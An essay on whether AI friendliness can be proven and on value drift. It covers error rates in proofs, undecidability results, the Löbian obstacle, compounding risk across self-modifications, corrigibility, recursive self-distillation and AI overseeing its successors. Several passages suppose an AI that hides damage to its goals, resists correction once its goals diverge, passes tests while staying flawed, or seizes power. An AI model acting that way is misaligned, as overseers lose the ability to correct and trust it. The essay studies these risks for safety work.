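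Nobody knows how often published proofs are wrong. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes on the question. In one, Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, thought that most of the new results he saw were true but that the proofs were "perhaps half the time plain wrong". Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition, and she could repair all but one without major changes to the theorems. So a flawed proof often has a true conclusion. This is less reassuring for friendliness than for mathematics, because mathematicians try to prove what long experience suggests is true, and nobody has comparable experience with superhuman AIs.

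Machine checking would remove most errors of this kind, and it is the strongest reason to prefer a formal derivation to an informal argument, but it cannot repair a bad specification. Yudkowsky was interested in logical uncertainty, the idea that one should assign probabilities even to mathematical claims, mainly as a way for an AI to reason about itself. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a critique of the Singularity Institute, pointed out that the same idea applies to a proof of friendliness, so even a proof would not provide certainty.

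### Goertzel's doubts and his own design

In his 2010 essay on the "Scary Idea", Goertzel doubted that provably safe AGI was feasible at all, partly because proofs apply to mathematical computers, whereas real computers are physical objects. People's understanding of physics has changed radically from time to time, he argued, and the next change might make the proof irrelevant. He added that no formal proof could rule out the possibility that aliens are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating us.

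Yudkowsky's narrower theorem mostly avoids the problem, because it depends on physics only through the assumption that the chips work. Engineers have tested transistors very thoroughly, and a new physical theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. The objection is much stronger against a theorem about the AI's effects on the world, since a superhuman AI might discover and use physics that its makers' model lacks. The aliens would be a danger with or without a proof, so they are no argument against having one.

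Goertzel also thought that "friendliness" was too nebulous to turn into a precise goal. In his view, people grasp human values largely through habit, empathy and particular experiences, and an AI would learn them best by interacting with people, a process that is hard to guarantee. Yudkowsky agreed that human values are complex. He had proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought further. Designers would then have to specify a procedure for finding human values instead of listing them. Goertzel considered this incredibly infeasible, but he admitted that his own alternatives were neither guaranteed to succeed nor neatly formalised. The vagueness of "friendliness" is his best objection, because no advance in proof technique would remove it. Designers could still prove narrower things, such as that a single flipped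 bit will not change the AI's goal, but they could argue only informally from those results that the AI is friendly.

His doubts about computing power came from his own attempt at a solution, GOLEM (goal-oriented learning meta-architecture). He thought that it might be a path to provably safe AGI, and that it was closer to one than anything the Institute had made public. But it needed far too much computation to be practical.

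His *Chinese Parent Theorem* sketches a design of this type. A goal evaluator outside the AI scores possible futures by how well they fulfil the goal. The title comes from a friend of Goertzel's, who remarked that a self-modifying AI needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it and keep nagging it about its original goals. Goertzel saw that his goal evaluator was basically such a parent. Inside the AI, a predictor estimates the results of each candidate program, and a hard-wired tester checks how well such predictors would have done on the system's recorded past. A searcher looks for better programs. A fixed metaprogram then installs whichever program has the highest estimated chance of achieving the goal, and part of the goal is to preserve this arrangement.

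Goertzel conjectured that one could prove such a system would keep its architecture while pursuing its goal, but he had finished only part of a proof. The result would depend on the goal evaluator working correctly and nobody tampering with the hardware. If the evaluator were an AI of the same design, it would need its own evaluator, and the series would have to end somewhere, perhaps with a human or some hard-wired code. He concluded that preserving a goal is probably not so hard if one restricts self-modification a little. He suspected that the really hard problem was creating an evaluator that could update the goal as the world changed and still keep to its spirit.

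None of this shows that every provable design must be impractical. Goertzel strongly suspected that high intelligence on realistic hardware requires some fundamental unpredictability, but he based this on neuroscience and his own design work, which are evidence only about brains and the designs he had tried. He told a reader that heuristic search could make his architecture feasible, but that it was unclear how strong the assumptions would have to be to yield any interesting theorems. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) looked for a practical and formally sound way to let an AGI rewrite itself while preserving certain critical invariants.

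### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers have argued that mathematics rules out any guarantee of safety. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues made one such argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which drew wide press attention after a journal published it in 2021. They grant that programmers can state exactly what counts as harm, then ask whether a program, Harm, could take any program and its input and always correctly determine whether running that program on that input would harm people.

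If a program called Harm could decide whether any given program would do harm, it could also solve the halting problem. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out some explicit harmful act. The new program does harm if and only if T stops, so Harm could determine whether T stops. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every program and input, so Harm cannot exist. Alfonseca and his colleagues concluded that containment is impossible too, because a containment system would have to block a superintelligence's program exactly when it was going to do harm.

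Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the result. For any property of what programs do that some programs have and others lack, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's written description. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a restatement of the case against verification, gives the example of whether a description has at most 100 states, which one can settle by counting. Safety concerns what a program does, so the theorem applies to safety.

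But the theorem is about a test that works on every program, and the designers of a friendly AI need a proof about only one. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge made this reply in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), noting that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is predictable. A checker can also be useful without deciding every case, if it accepts a program only when it finds a proof of safety and rejects all the others. Rice's theorem permits this, and a cautious team would accept losing a few harmless designs.

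Alfonseca and his colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They acknowledged that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But they thought those restrictions would make it useless for a superintelligence, because they thought a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input. CSER answered that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program in principle, and we do not usually conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

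Even if the assumption holds, too little follows from it. A web browser runs programs written by strangers. Its designers cannot predict what each program will do, but they can still try to prove that none of them can read the user's files, because every request has to go through the browser. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed something similar for AI. A "judge" program checks each output and replaces any that fails with one that passes. The combined system's output then always passes, provided that the AI always finishes computing its output. An ordinary neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations, but an agent that runs a network in a loop may not, so they would force it to stop after a limited number of steps. More generally, they showed how to build infinitely many systems that provably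 have a property, by starting with components proven to have it and combining them only in ways that preserve it. They conceded that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, which is the specification problem again.

There is some dispute about the negative result. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) argues that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether a trait such as being contained or moral is decidable for arbitrary machines. The case for proof does not depend on this argument, since a proof about one system is possible whether or not Fox is right.

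Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements unprovable. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, these include some true statements about an AI's safety, so an AI could be safe even if nobody could prove it within the chosen system. If so, the critic in the March 2010 quarrel was wrong to call the distinction between friendliness and provable friendliness illusory, at least if "provable" has its mathematical meaning. Gödel's result does not show that any AI people would want to build would be safe but impossible to prove safe.

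### The chance that the proof is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what to believe when an argument puts the risk of disaster extremely low but may itself contain a mistake. Let X mean that the catastrophe occurs, and A that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and it is usually the only one of these numbers that a safety report provides. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The total probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

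Now apply the formula to a proof of friendliness. Suppose that a sound proof implies a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, perhaps from faulty hardware. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the proof or the specification is flawed, and that the AI fails in 20% of such cases. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002

That is about 0.2%, or one in 500, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If better hardware cut the one-in-a-billion risk to one in a trillion, the total would still be about 0.2%, whereas halving the chance of a flaw would halve the total.

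The 1% and the 20% are illustrative, but a 1% chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Their main case was particle accelerator safety. One influential analysis put the chance that the RHIC collider on Long Island would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a flaw. The argument relied on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. They corrected the argument,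 and the estimated risk was still tiny.

Physicists have given even lower figures for other collider disasters. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure they made no mistake. Allowing for error nearly always raises an estimate that is already close to zero, because the true risk can't be much lower but could be much higher.

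Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into the adequacy of its theory, the adequacy of its model and the correctness of its calculations, and multiplied the probabilities. One can do the same with the four parts of a friendliness proof. Suppose the derivation has a 99.9% chance of being right, the description of the system 99%, the world model 98% and the specification 90%, each assuming the earlier parts are right. The whole argument then has about an 87% chance of being sound. If the AI fails in 20% of the remaining cases, the risk is about 2.6%. Making the derivation perfect would hardly change this, but raising the specification to 99% would bring the risk below 1%. With figures like these, a team should spend most of its effort on the specification, which it cannot prove correct.

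The probability of disaster given a flawed argument, 20% in this example, is the hardest number to estimate. Someone who accepts MIRI's slogan that an unproved AI "definitely won't work" might put it near 100%, in which case a 1% chance of a flaw means about a 1% risk of disaster. Goertzel would presumably have put it much lower. A proof could be well worth having in either case. If a similar AI without a proof would fail 20% of the time, the proof in the first example reduces the risk about a hundredfold.

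Independent safeguards reduce the risk further. If a separate method of confinement would prevent nine out of ten of the disasters that a flawed proof would allow, the 0.2% falls to 0.02%. The safeguards have to be independent because tests that use the same mistaken definition of "friendly" as the proof will pass the same bad AI.

Provable friendliness is therefore a probabilistic standard too. Someone who insists on a proof before running an AI still accepts some risk of disaster, perhaps one in 500 on the figures above. If other evidence put the risk from an unproved system at one in 500 as well, the missing proof would be no reason to reject that system.

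## Why might high reliability per step not be enough?

The one-in-500 risk worked out above applies to an AI that people switch on once. If an AI rewrites itself repeatedly, each change could damage its goals. Yudkowsky's technical case for proof depends on how these small risks add up.

Let p be the chance that one self-modification corrupts the AI's goals, given that every earlier one left them intact. If p is the same each time, the chance that the goals survive n modifications is

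(1 − p)^n

Yudkowsky used a billion modifications as his example when he answered a critique of the Singularity Institute's plans. If each modification has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing to preserve the AI's goals, the chance that at least one fails is about 63%. If the chance per modification is one in a million, failure is practically certain. Keeping the total risk to 1% requires a chance of about one in a hundred billion per modification.

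Ordinary testing cannot show that a risk is as low as one in a hundred billion. After N independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3/N. A bound that low would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, and the trials would have to resemble the real modifications. This is why Yudkowsky thought statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic.

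He overstated the arithmetic slightly when he wrote that any independent chance of failure per modification adds up to nearly 1 over a billion modifications. If the chance is one in a trillion per modification, the total chance of failure is only 0.1%. His point was that he knew of no way to make the chance per modification small enough without something like proof.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) explained why self-modification worried them more than an AI's other actions. If a tactic fails, the AI can update its model of the world and try again. But it may have to make a million code changes in a row without one catastrophe, and an AI with damaged goals may not want to repair them. They expected most AIs to want to keep their goals, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. But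 this protects an AI only if it can correctly predict what a change will do to it, so they worried that an AI would damage its goals by mistake.

### What a proof would change

In a 2005 remark about long proofs, which MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky explained why he wanted friendliness to be proven. If each step of an informal argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, an argument of 10,000 steps has about a 63% chance of containing an error. The risk does not accumulate this way in a machine-checked proof, because the same program applies the same rules to every line.

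The same reasoning applies to an AI that changes its code only after checking a proof that the change preserves its goals. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the checker or the axioms are faulty, and nothing else can go wrong. All the changes share this one risk instead of each adding its own, so the total risk is at most one in 1,000 whether the AI makes ten changes or a billion.

Yudkowsky's model for this was verified chip design, in which people guide the proof and a machine checks it. Around 2006 he gave the example of a chip with 155 million transistors, which its makers cannot patch after selling it.

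The chip also matters because an AI's code runs on it. A chip is almost perfectly deterministic, meaning that the same program in the same state does the same thing every time. We can therefore learn a great deal about what the machine will do by proving a theorem about its code. We can't predict the world outside the chip this way. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the program could not show that it would beat him, but it might show that it was searching for winning positions and not losing ones.

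Such proofs would only preserve the goal that the programmers had given the AI, whether it was the right one or not.

### The Löbian obstacle

The plan also needs an AI that can prove things about its successors, and here it runs into a problem in logic. Suppose an AI, A1, will build a successor only after proving that it is safe. It is considering A2, which will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. A1 cannot foresee everything A2 will do, especially if A2 is more intelligent, so it has to reason in general terms:

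1. A2 acts only when it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever A2 proves is true.
3. So A2's actions are safe.

If both use the same proof system, A1 cannot establish the second step. Löb's theorem says that if a system strong enough for arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it can already prove S. A system that proved this about every statement would therefore prove every statement, which would make it inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot certify that everything it proves is true, and A1 cannot approve even a trivially different copy of itself in this way. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes this as an inability to form trust. It is called the Löbian obstacle, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff only partly overcame it in 2013.

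A1 could approve a successor that used a weaker proof system, if A1 could prove that the weaker system was reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor, so each generation of AI could prove less than the one before.

In one forum discussion, a machine learning researcher who had worked on program verification doubted that any of this mattered in practice, because the AI can choose to make changes that are easy to check. For example, it could divide the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and check every possible move between them. A defender of MIRI's work replied that the first AI would also need assurance about its millionth descendant, whose design it could not understand. It would have to argue that each generation builds only safe successors because the previous generation did, and Löb's theorem is an obstacle to that argument.

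The defender was right that a very long chain needs this kind of argument. But people do not reason by proof in a fixed formal system, and the defender accepted that ordinary human reasoning does not run into the obstacle. The defender doubted whether such reasoning could ever be reliable enough for billions of changes. How much the obstacle matters therefore depends partly on how many changes there will be.

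### Do the risks really multiply?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought that talk of billions of changes was misleading and that "tens" was more realistic, even in the most extreme case. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he pointed out that ten improvements of 30% each make a system more than 13 times as productive. By then the AI is so much better at designing AIs that the earlier work is obsolete.

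With only ten changes, the risk per change, p, can be as high as 0.1% while the total risk stays at about 1%. About 3,000 trials without a failure would support a p of 0.1%. One commenter objected that 30% is a large improvement for a single software change in machine learning. But if each change brought only a 3% improvement, about 90 changes would give the same gain as ten changes of 30%.

Christiano expected the objection that each large change consists of many small ones, and answered that developers can collect the small changes into a package and examine it as a whole before using it. He estimated that waiting for a 30% improvement would slow progress by less than 25%. He also noted that ordinary software updates contain many features without being overwhelmingly likely to fail, and that related changes often fail together.

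That last point undermines the formula. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 changes to itself, each with a 0.1% chance of corrupting its goals. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change corrupts them is about 63%. But suppose the only danger is a flaw in the procedure for approving changes, and there is a 0.1% chance that this flaw exists and makes every change fail. Each change, considered alone, still has a 0.1% chance of failing, but the total risk is also 0.1%, because the changes either all fail or all succeed.

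A shared cause of error is worse when it affects the safeguards, because they can all miss the same flaw. Three reviewers who each miss one flaw in a hundred would together miss only one in a million if their mistakes were independent, but they might still miss one in a hundred if they all learned from the same faulty manual.

The risk may also fall as the AI improves. Suppose it is 1% for the first change and halves each time. The total can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, which is

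1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + ... = 2%

So the total risk stays below 2% however long the AI continues. A slower decline may not be enough. If the risk is 1% for the first change, half of that for the second, a third of that for the third and so on, the total reaches about 19% after a billion changes and keeps rising towards 100%. The risk per change might not fall at all, since later changes may be larger and harder to understand.

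Repairing an AI's damaged goals solves the problem only if irreparable damage is extremely rare or the number of steps is small. Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of damaging a sound AI's goals, and a damaged AI has a 50% chance of being repaired at each step. In the long run, the AI's goals will be damaged only about 0.2% of the time. But if 1% of the damage is impossible to repair, perhaps because the AI hides it, the risk of permanent damage is one in 100,000 per step, or about 63% over 100,000 steps.

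Christiano thought irreparable damage would be rare, because only an unusual bug would leave a program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal. Older versions of an AI could monitor their successors, and an unexpected situation was unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once. He also thought an AI with human-level judgement and the right values could decide for itself how much caution each change deserved, so people did not need to solve the whole problem in advance.

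One reply to Christiano's essay was that an AI might become very good at programming and mathematics before it had that judgement. It could then redesign itself without knowing how to keep its goals, a situation Nick Bostrom called a "competence gap". Christiano accepted that abilities would develop unevenly, but he thought it would be surprising if an AI understood why its successor would be effective without being able to understand why it would be motivated to do the right things.

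I find no proof on either side that settles how wide the gap would be. 

### Would a roughly corrigible AI correct itself?

In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) later gave a more general reason to expect mistakes to be repaired. He called an AI corrigible if it helps people find and correct their mistakes in building it, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Such an AI should also help ensure that later AIs do the same.

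Most agents would rather build successors that share their own preferences, so an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what people want would normally pass the error on. A corrigible AI would prefer successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences imperfectly, it knows the overseer would like it to understand them better. Christiano therefore expected a sufficiently corrigible AI to become more corrigible over time. He compared this process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

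If Christiano is right, designers need only get close enough at the start, and small errors will shrink instead of accumulating. But his argument does not cover every AI with roughly good values. An AI that accepts correction only because it thinks this serves its own long-term goals may start to resist when those goals differ slightly from its overseer's. Christiano also conceded that some small changes would put an AI outside the range in which errors shrink, and that corrigibility learned in training would not protect against failures of that training.

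Yudkowsky worried that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than humans, then behave very differently when it reconsidered the same principle after becoming more intelligent. Christiano, who like Yudkowsky had no such AI to study, replied that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasoned, so it would not be a rule that the AI might one day re-examine.

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) objected that people and AIs can repair only the faults they can detect. He compared the task to building a new kind of cargo ship and testing it only on a lake. The builders will soon fix the leaks, but the ship also has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, so they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

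After an AI has carried out large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about its own aims, it may discover a desire that it never had occasion to act on. Asking a cooperative AI to report such flaws beforehand helps only a little, because the AI, too, has to guess how it will change. When developers train a model against examples of bad behaviour, they may remove the cause or merely teach the model to pass the test.

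Gillen concluded that this route to a corrigible AI was "near guaranteed to fail". He reached that estimate by imagining how different designs might pass every test but fail later, and he admitted that searching for flaws in this way could exaggerate the risk. The ship analogy supports a weaker conclusion, that success in tests is weak evidence of success in conditions the tests don't resemble. That is still a serious objection to Christiano, and it doesn't depend on there being a billion changes, since one hidden flaw present from the beginning would be enough to cause a later failure.

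### When AI helps to train its successor

Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that edits its own code. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on vast numbers of values called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly adjusting these weights to improve its performance. The chips are as deterministic as before, but no line of code specifies the network's goals, so there is no obvious property that a proof could show the AI preserves when it changes itself.

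The many small adjustments in a training run all respond to the same training data and the same scoring method, so their risks to the model's goals are not independent. A fault in the scoring can repeatedly push the model in the wrong direction, while a good scoring method can undo earlier errors. The calculation that assumes a shared cause is therefore a better guide than the one that assumes a billion independent risks, at least within one run.

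Errors can still build up from one run to the next. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) studied self-distillation, in which models are trained on their own output. Models that began aligned could become more misaligned over successive rounds, even when the process started from their own safe responses. The first model did not appear unsafe, so checking only that model would have missed the problem.

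The result shows that safe-looking training text is not enough to keep a series of models safe. It does not show that each round carried an independent risk, because the researchers had only an initial hypothesis about the cause. They left AI agents and other kinds of recursive improvement for later work. The result also does not refute Christiano, whose argument was about an AI that tries to help people correct its successor, while these models only supplied training text.

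Developers can respond by checking every round. *SAHOO* (2026) proposed a framework that looks for drift before it compounds, adds a training penalty to preserve safety constraints, and guards against a return to hazardous behaviour. The researchers tested it on three types of benchmark task. Such checks could supply the repair that the simple formula leaves out, but Gillen's objection also applies to them, since they can respond only to drift they detect.

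Performance tests may also fail to show what an AI's descendants will be like. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues studied coding agents that edit their own codebases, and found that an agent's benchmark score was a poor guide to its potential for further self-improvement. They measured productivity, not safety, but someone choosing between two versions of an AI still needs to know what their descendants will be like.

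Christiano's suggestion that older AIs could watch newer ones has become a practical proposal. In the AI 2027 forecast, a fictional company trains a model whose written reasoning people can read and uses it to help build a safer model. That model then oversees a more advanced one whose reasoning people cannot follow, and the process continues. Gillen objected that the company would have selected the first trusted model for looking corrigible. If that appearance was misleading, every later check would depend on the same mistake. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith was more hopeful. He thought there was "a real shot" at safely using AI for safety research, but he saw many ways to fail.

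AI has begun to do part of this work. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* describes using current models to improve themselves as an emerging paradigm in AI development, and warns that people are about to hand over the development of frontier AI to AI itself.

People who might catch a mistake would be handing more of the work to AI systems that could make the same mistake. If one model both does the research and helps judge the result, a blind spot could affect both the research and the judgment. Adding more checks by that model would reduce the risk much less than adding the same number of independent checks.

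## Does friendliness without a guarantee decay?

The critic in the March 2010 exchange worried about value drift, a more general problem than damage from faulty rewrites. Values could drift without any fault in anyone's code, and in a civilisation of humans or uploads as well as in an AI. The critic thought this risk made the lack of a guarantee fatal to the case for brain emulation.

### The argument from drift

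The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human preference is complex, so a full description of it would contain a great deal of information.
2. The detail matters. Losing even a fairly small part of it would be very bad by the standard of the original preference.
3. Unless somebody rigorously controls how preference changes, it follows a random walk, in which each change is unrelated to the one before.
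4. An agent whose preference has changed acts on the new preference, so it has no reason to change back.
5. Therefore the far future is lost by the standard of the original preference, even if no single change along the way looks dangerous.

The critic used "preference" to mean what someone would prefer after learning and thinking as much as anyone could, rather than their likes or wants. In this sense, a person who stops liking coffee has not changed preference, and neither has a voter who switches sides after learning a new fact.

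The claim that a changed agent will not change back is a claim about stability. A system is locally stable around a point if it returns towards that point after any sufficiently small deviation, so it stays nearby indefinitely unless something disturbs it too much. A marble at the bottom of a bowl is stable. On a flat table, a marble stays wherever a push leaves it, and the next push starts from there. The critic thought human preference was like the marble on the table. If one generation cares slightly less about honesty than its parents did, it will raise its children by its own standards. Those children may then come to care less about strangers as well, without regaining the lost concern for honesty.

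The critic expected the drift to end eventually, when some agency settled on a consistent preference and built its own friendly AI to protect it. By then, the agency's preference would no longer exactly match the original. People who had already lost the fight for their own preference could only hope that the drift would stop soon enough for the new preference to still resemble theirs.

According to the essay, no one knows enough about the future of human preference to say that it will never stabilise. It clearly has not stabilised yet, but that does not show that it never will.

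### How far would preference drift?

Suppose that one number measured how far a civilisation's preference had moved from the original, and that each step raised or lowered that number by one at random. The typical distance after n steps (the square root of the average squared distance) would be √n, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. If each step were a human generation of 25 years, preference would typically be 10 units away after 100 steps (2,500 years) and 100 units away after 10,000 steps (250,000 years).

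A civilisation is unlikely to recover the original preference by luck. A random walk along a line eventually returns to its starting point, but one on a three-dimensional grid has only about a one in three chance of ever returning. A complex preference can presumably vary in far more than three ways, so random drift would be even less likely to restore it.

Now suppose that something pulls preference back by a tenth of its distance before each new step. The typical distance D then settles at the value for which the pull and the new step balance:

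D² = 0.81 D² + 1, so D = √(1/0.19) ≈ 2.3

Preference gets close to this distance within about 20 steps and stays there, whether the process runs for 100 steps or 10,000. Even if the pull is only a hundredth of the distance, preference settles about 7 units away. So even a weak correction stops the drift from growing, as long as it never fails. The critic's conclusion holds only if there is no lasting correction.

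The critic gave a good reason why a changed agent would not correct itself, but influences other than the agent's preferences can correct it. Each human generation is born with nearly the same kind of brain as the last, including its capacities for pain, boredom and affection. People also read old books and live among others who have not changed in the same way. An upload would begin with a human brain too, but its owners could edit it, and its copies would inherit the edits. That would weaken the biological correction, and competition among uploads might also push their values in a particular direction.

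A steady push can be worse than a random walk. If each step moves preference an average of a tenth of a unit in the same direction, 10,000 steps move it 1,000 units, ten times as far as chance alone would.

These distances don't measure how much value a civilisation would lose. If a future loses half its remaining value for every five units of drift, it keeps about 73% at 2.3 units and about a millionth at 100 units. If it loses half for every 100 units, it typically keeps about half even after a random walk of 10,000 steps. The critic's conclusion therefore depends as much on how fragile value is as on the amount of drift.

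### Is human value fragile?

The best-known argument for fragility is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless it reliably inherited the details of human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people judge changes to their morals. He imagined a mind that had nearly all human values but lacked boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might have the feelings that people most enjoy without caring whether those feelings were about anything real. It would feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this was possible.

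Yudkowsky claimed that more than one possible loss would be fatal, not that every small loss would be. He was also happy with the idea of a galaxy full of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. In his view, losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value, but humans might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only those three. If so, a civilisation could drift a long way in most respects without much harm.

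All these examples describe minds that lack some part of human value altogether. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, one contributor guessed that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, and had a medium chance of something like human boredom. For an AI built by careless programmers, the guesses were medium for pleasure and pain and low for boredom. An emulation would have both from the start, because it copies a human. Applying the examples to emulations therefore requires a further reason to think that gradual change would remove a whole quality such as boredom. The ability to edit one's own mind might be such a reason. Yudkowsky warned that once such a quality had gone, there would be "nothing left to want to bring it back".

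*An even deeper atheism* (Carlsmith, 2024) gives a more general argument for fragility. Two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases and still recommend very different things in extreme ones. A classical utilitarian wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while a negative utilitarian cares only about reducing suffering. Both would pay for painkillers. With unlimited power, however, the classical utilitarian might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might empty it of life. The harder an agent searches for the best outcome by its own values, the further it gets from the cases where others would agree with it. Carlsmith did not consider the argument airtight, and thought someone still had to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

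The argument is much stronger for a single AI that rearranges the galaxies than for a society whose members have somewhat wrong values, because the society may never pursue any of those values to an extreme. A forum commenter made the related point that getting one digit of a phone number wrong reaches the wrong person, while a phone book that loses one number in ten is still 90% intact. Many human values seem to resemble the entries in a phone book, since a person who stops enjoying fishing can still enjoy music.

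Goertzel took past changes as a sign that human value is robust, and he expected it to keep evolving together with AI. History shows that people keep finding things to value, but not that their ancestors would have valued the same things, and the critic was judging by the ancestors' standard. English has similarly lasted for more than a thousand years while changing so much that King Alfred could not have followed a modern conversation.

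In *But exactly how complex and fragile* (2019), the AI researcher Katja Grace was not convinced that fragility made the problem "world-destroyingly hard". She pointed out that in the usual examples, somebody writes down what people value and leaves out a whole item, such as consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine learning system trained on many faces makes smaller mistakes, and most of the faces it draws look like faces. She expected an AI that learned human values from examples to get them somewhat wrong too, but to come much closer than a written list. One reader replied that an AI searching for the highest score would find and exploit the errors in its model of morality. This is the problem of extreme cases again, which drawing typical faces does not test.

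Grace thought speed mattered more. A hard takeoff would leave no time for corrections, but if AI gradually becomes a large part of the world's systems, people can go on modifying it. The outcome then depends on how quickly they correct its errors compared with how quickly its influence grows. Many existing agents, including corporations and political movements, already have aims that differ from broad human values, and law and social pressure restrain them. Grace was in effect claiming that there is a pull back towards human values. She had no measurement of its strength and said she had seen little analysis of such questions.

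In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith accepted fragility for one kind of AI. He granted that an AI will create a world that is roughly worthless by human standards if its long-term goals are not exactly right and it pursues them extremely hard. But he thought developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects any chance to seize power.

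An AI could reject such a chance because it objects to the action itself, whatever the consequences. Carlsmith compared this to a person who refuses to tell a lie now even though refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. The AI's motives could be very different from a human's, so long as it behaved safely in the dangerous situations it actually met. Similarly, altered pictures that would not fool a human can fool image classifiers, yet the classifiers may still be reliable enough for practical use.

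Carlsmith conceded that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples did not quite forbid. He also thought it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have alien motives. But if his proposal worked, an AI would not need exactly the right values to be safe. People would still give the instructions, and their values could drift while the AI obeyed them. His proposal therefore weakens the case for a proof about the AI's values but does not reduce the critic's worry about human values.

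### Have human values always changed?

The author replied that preferences, including the author's own, had always changed. The critic answered that the author's past self would have wanted to keep its preference, just as the present self would rather keep the present one. The critic also suspected that the author was describing surface reactions to new knowledge and surroundings, not what the author would prefer after reflecting as fully as possible.

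The two answers are hard to use together. If history records only surface reactions, then centuries of changing attitudes are no evidence that preferences drift, because a slave owner in 1750 and an abolitionist in 1850 might have agreed completely if both had thought for long enough. If preferences really did change, that is good evidence of drift, but the critic then has to say that the end of slavery was a loss by the slave owner's standard. That may be true, but few people would see it as a reason to have prevented abolition.

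Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases conversations in which Robin Hanson argued about this with Grace and with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Grace suggested that instrumental values, the things people want as a means to something else, had changed a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness had changed much less. Hanson replied that people in the ancient world cared much less about happiness than people do today. He also doubted that anyone could tell core values from instrumental ones, since people do not know whether they want profits in order to be liked or the other way around.

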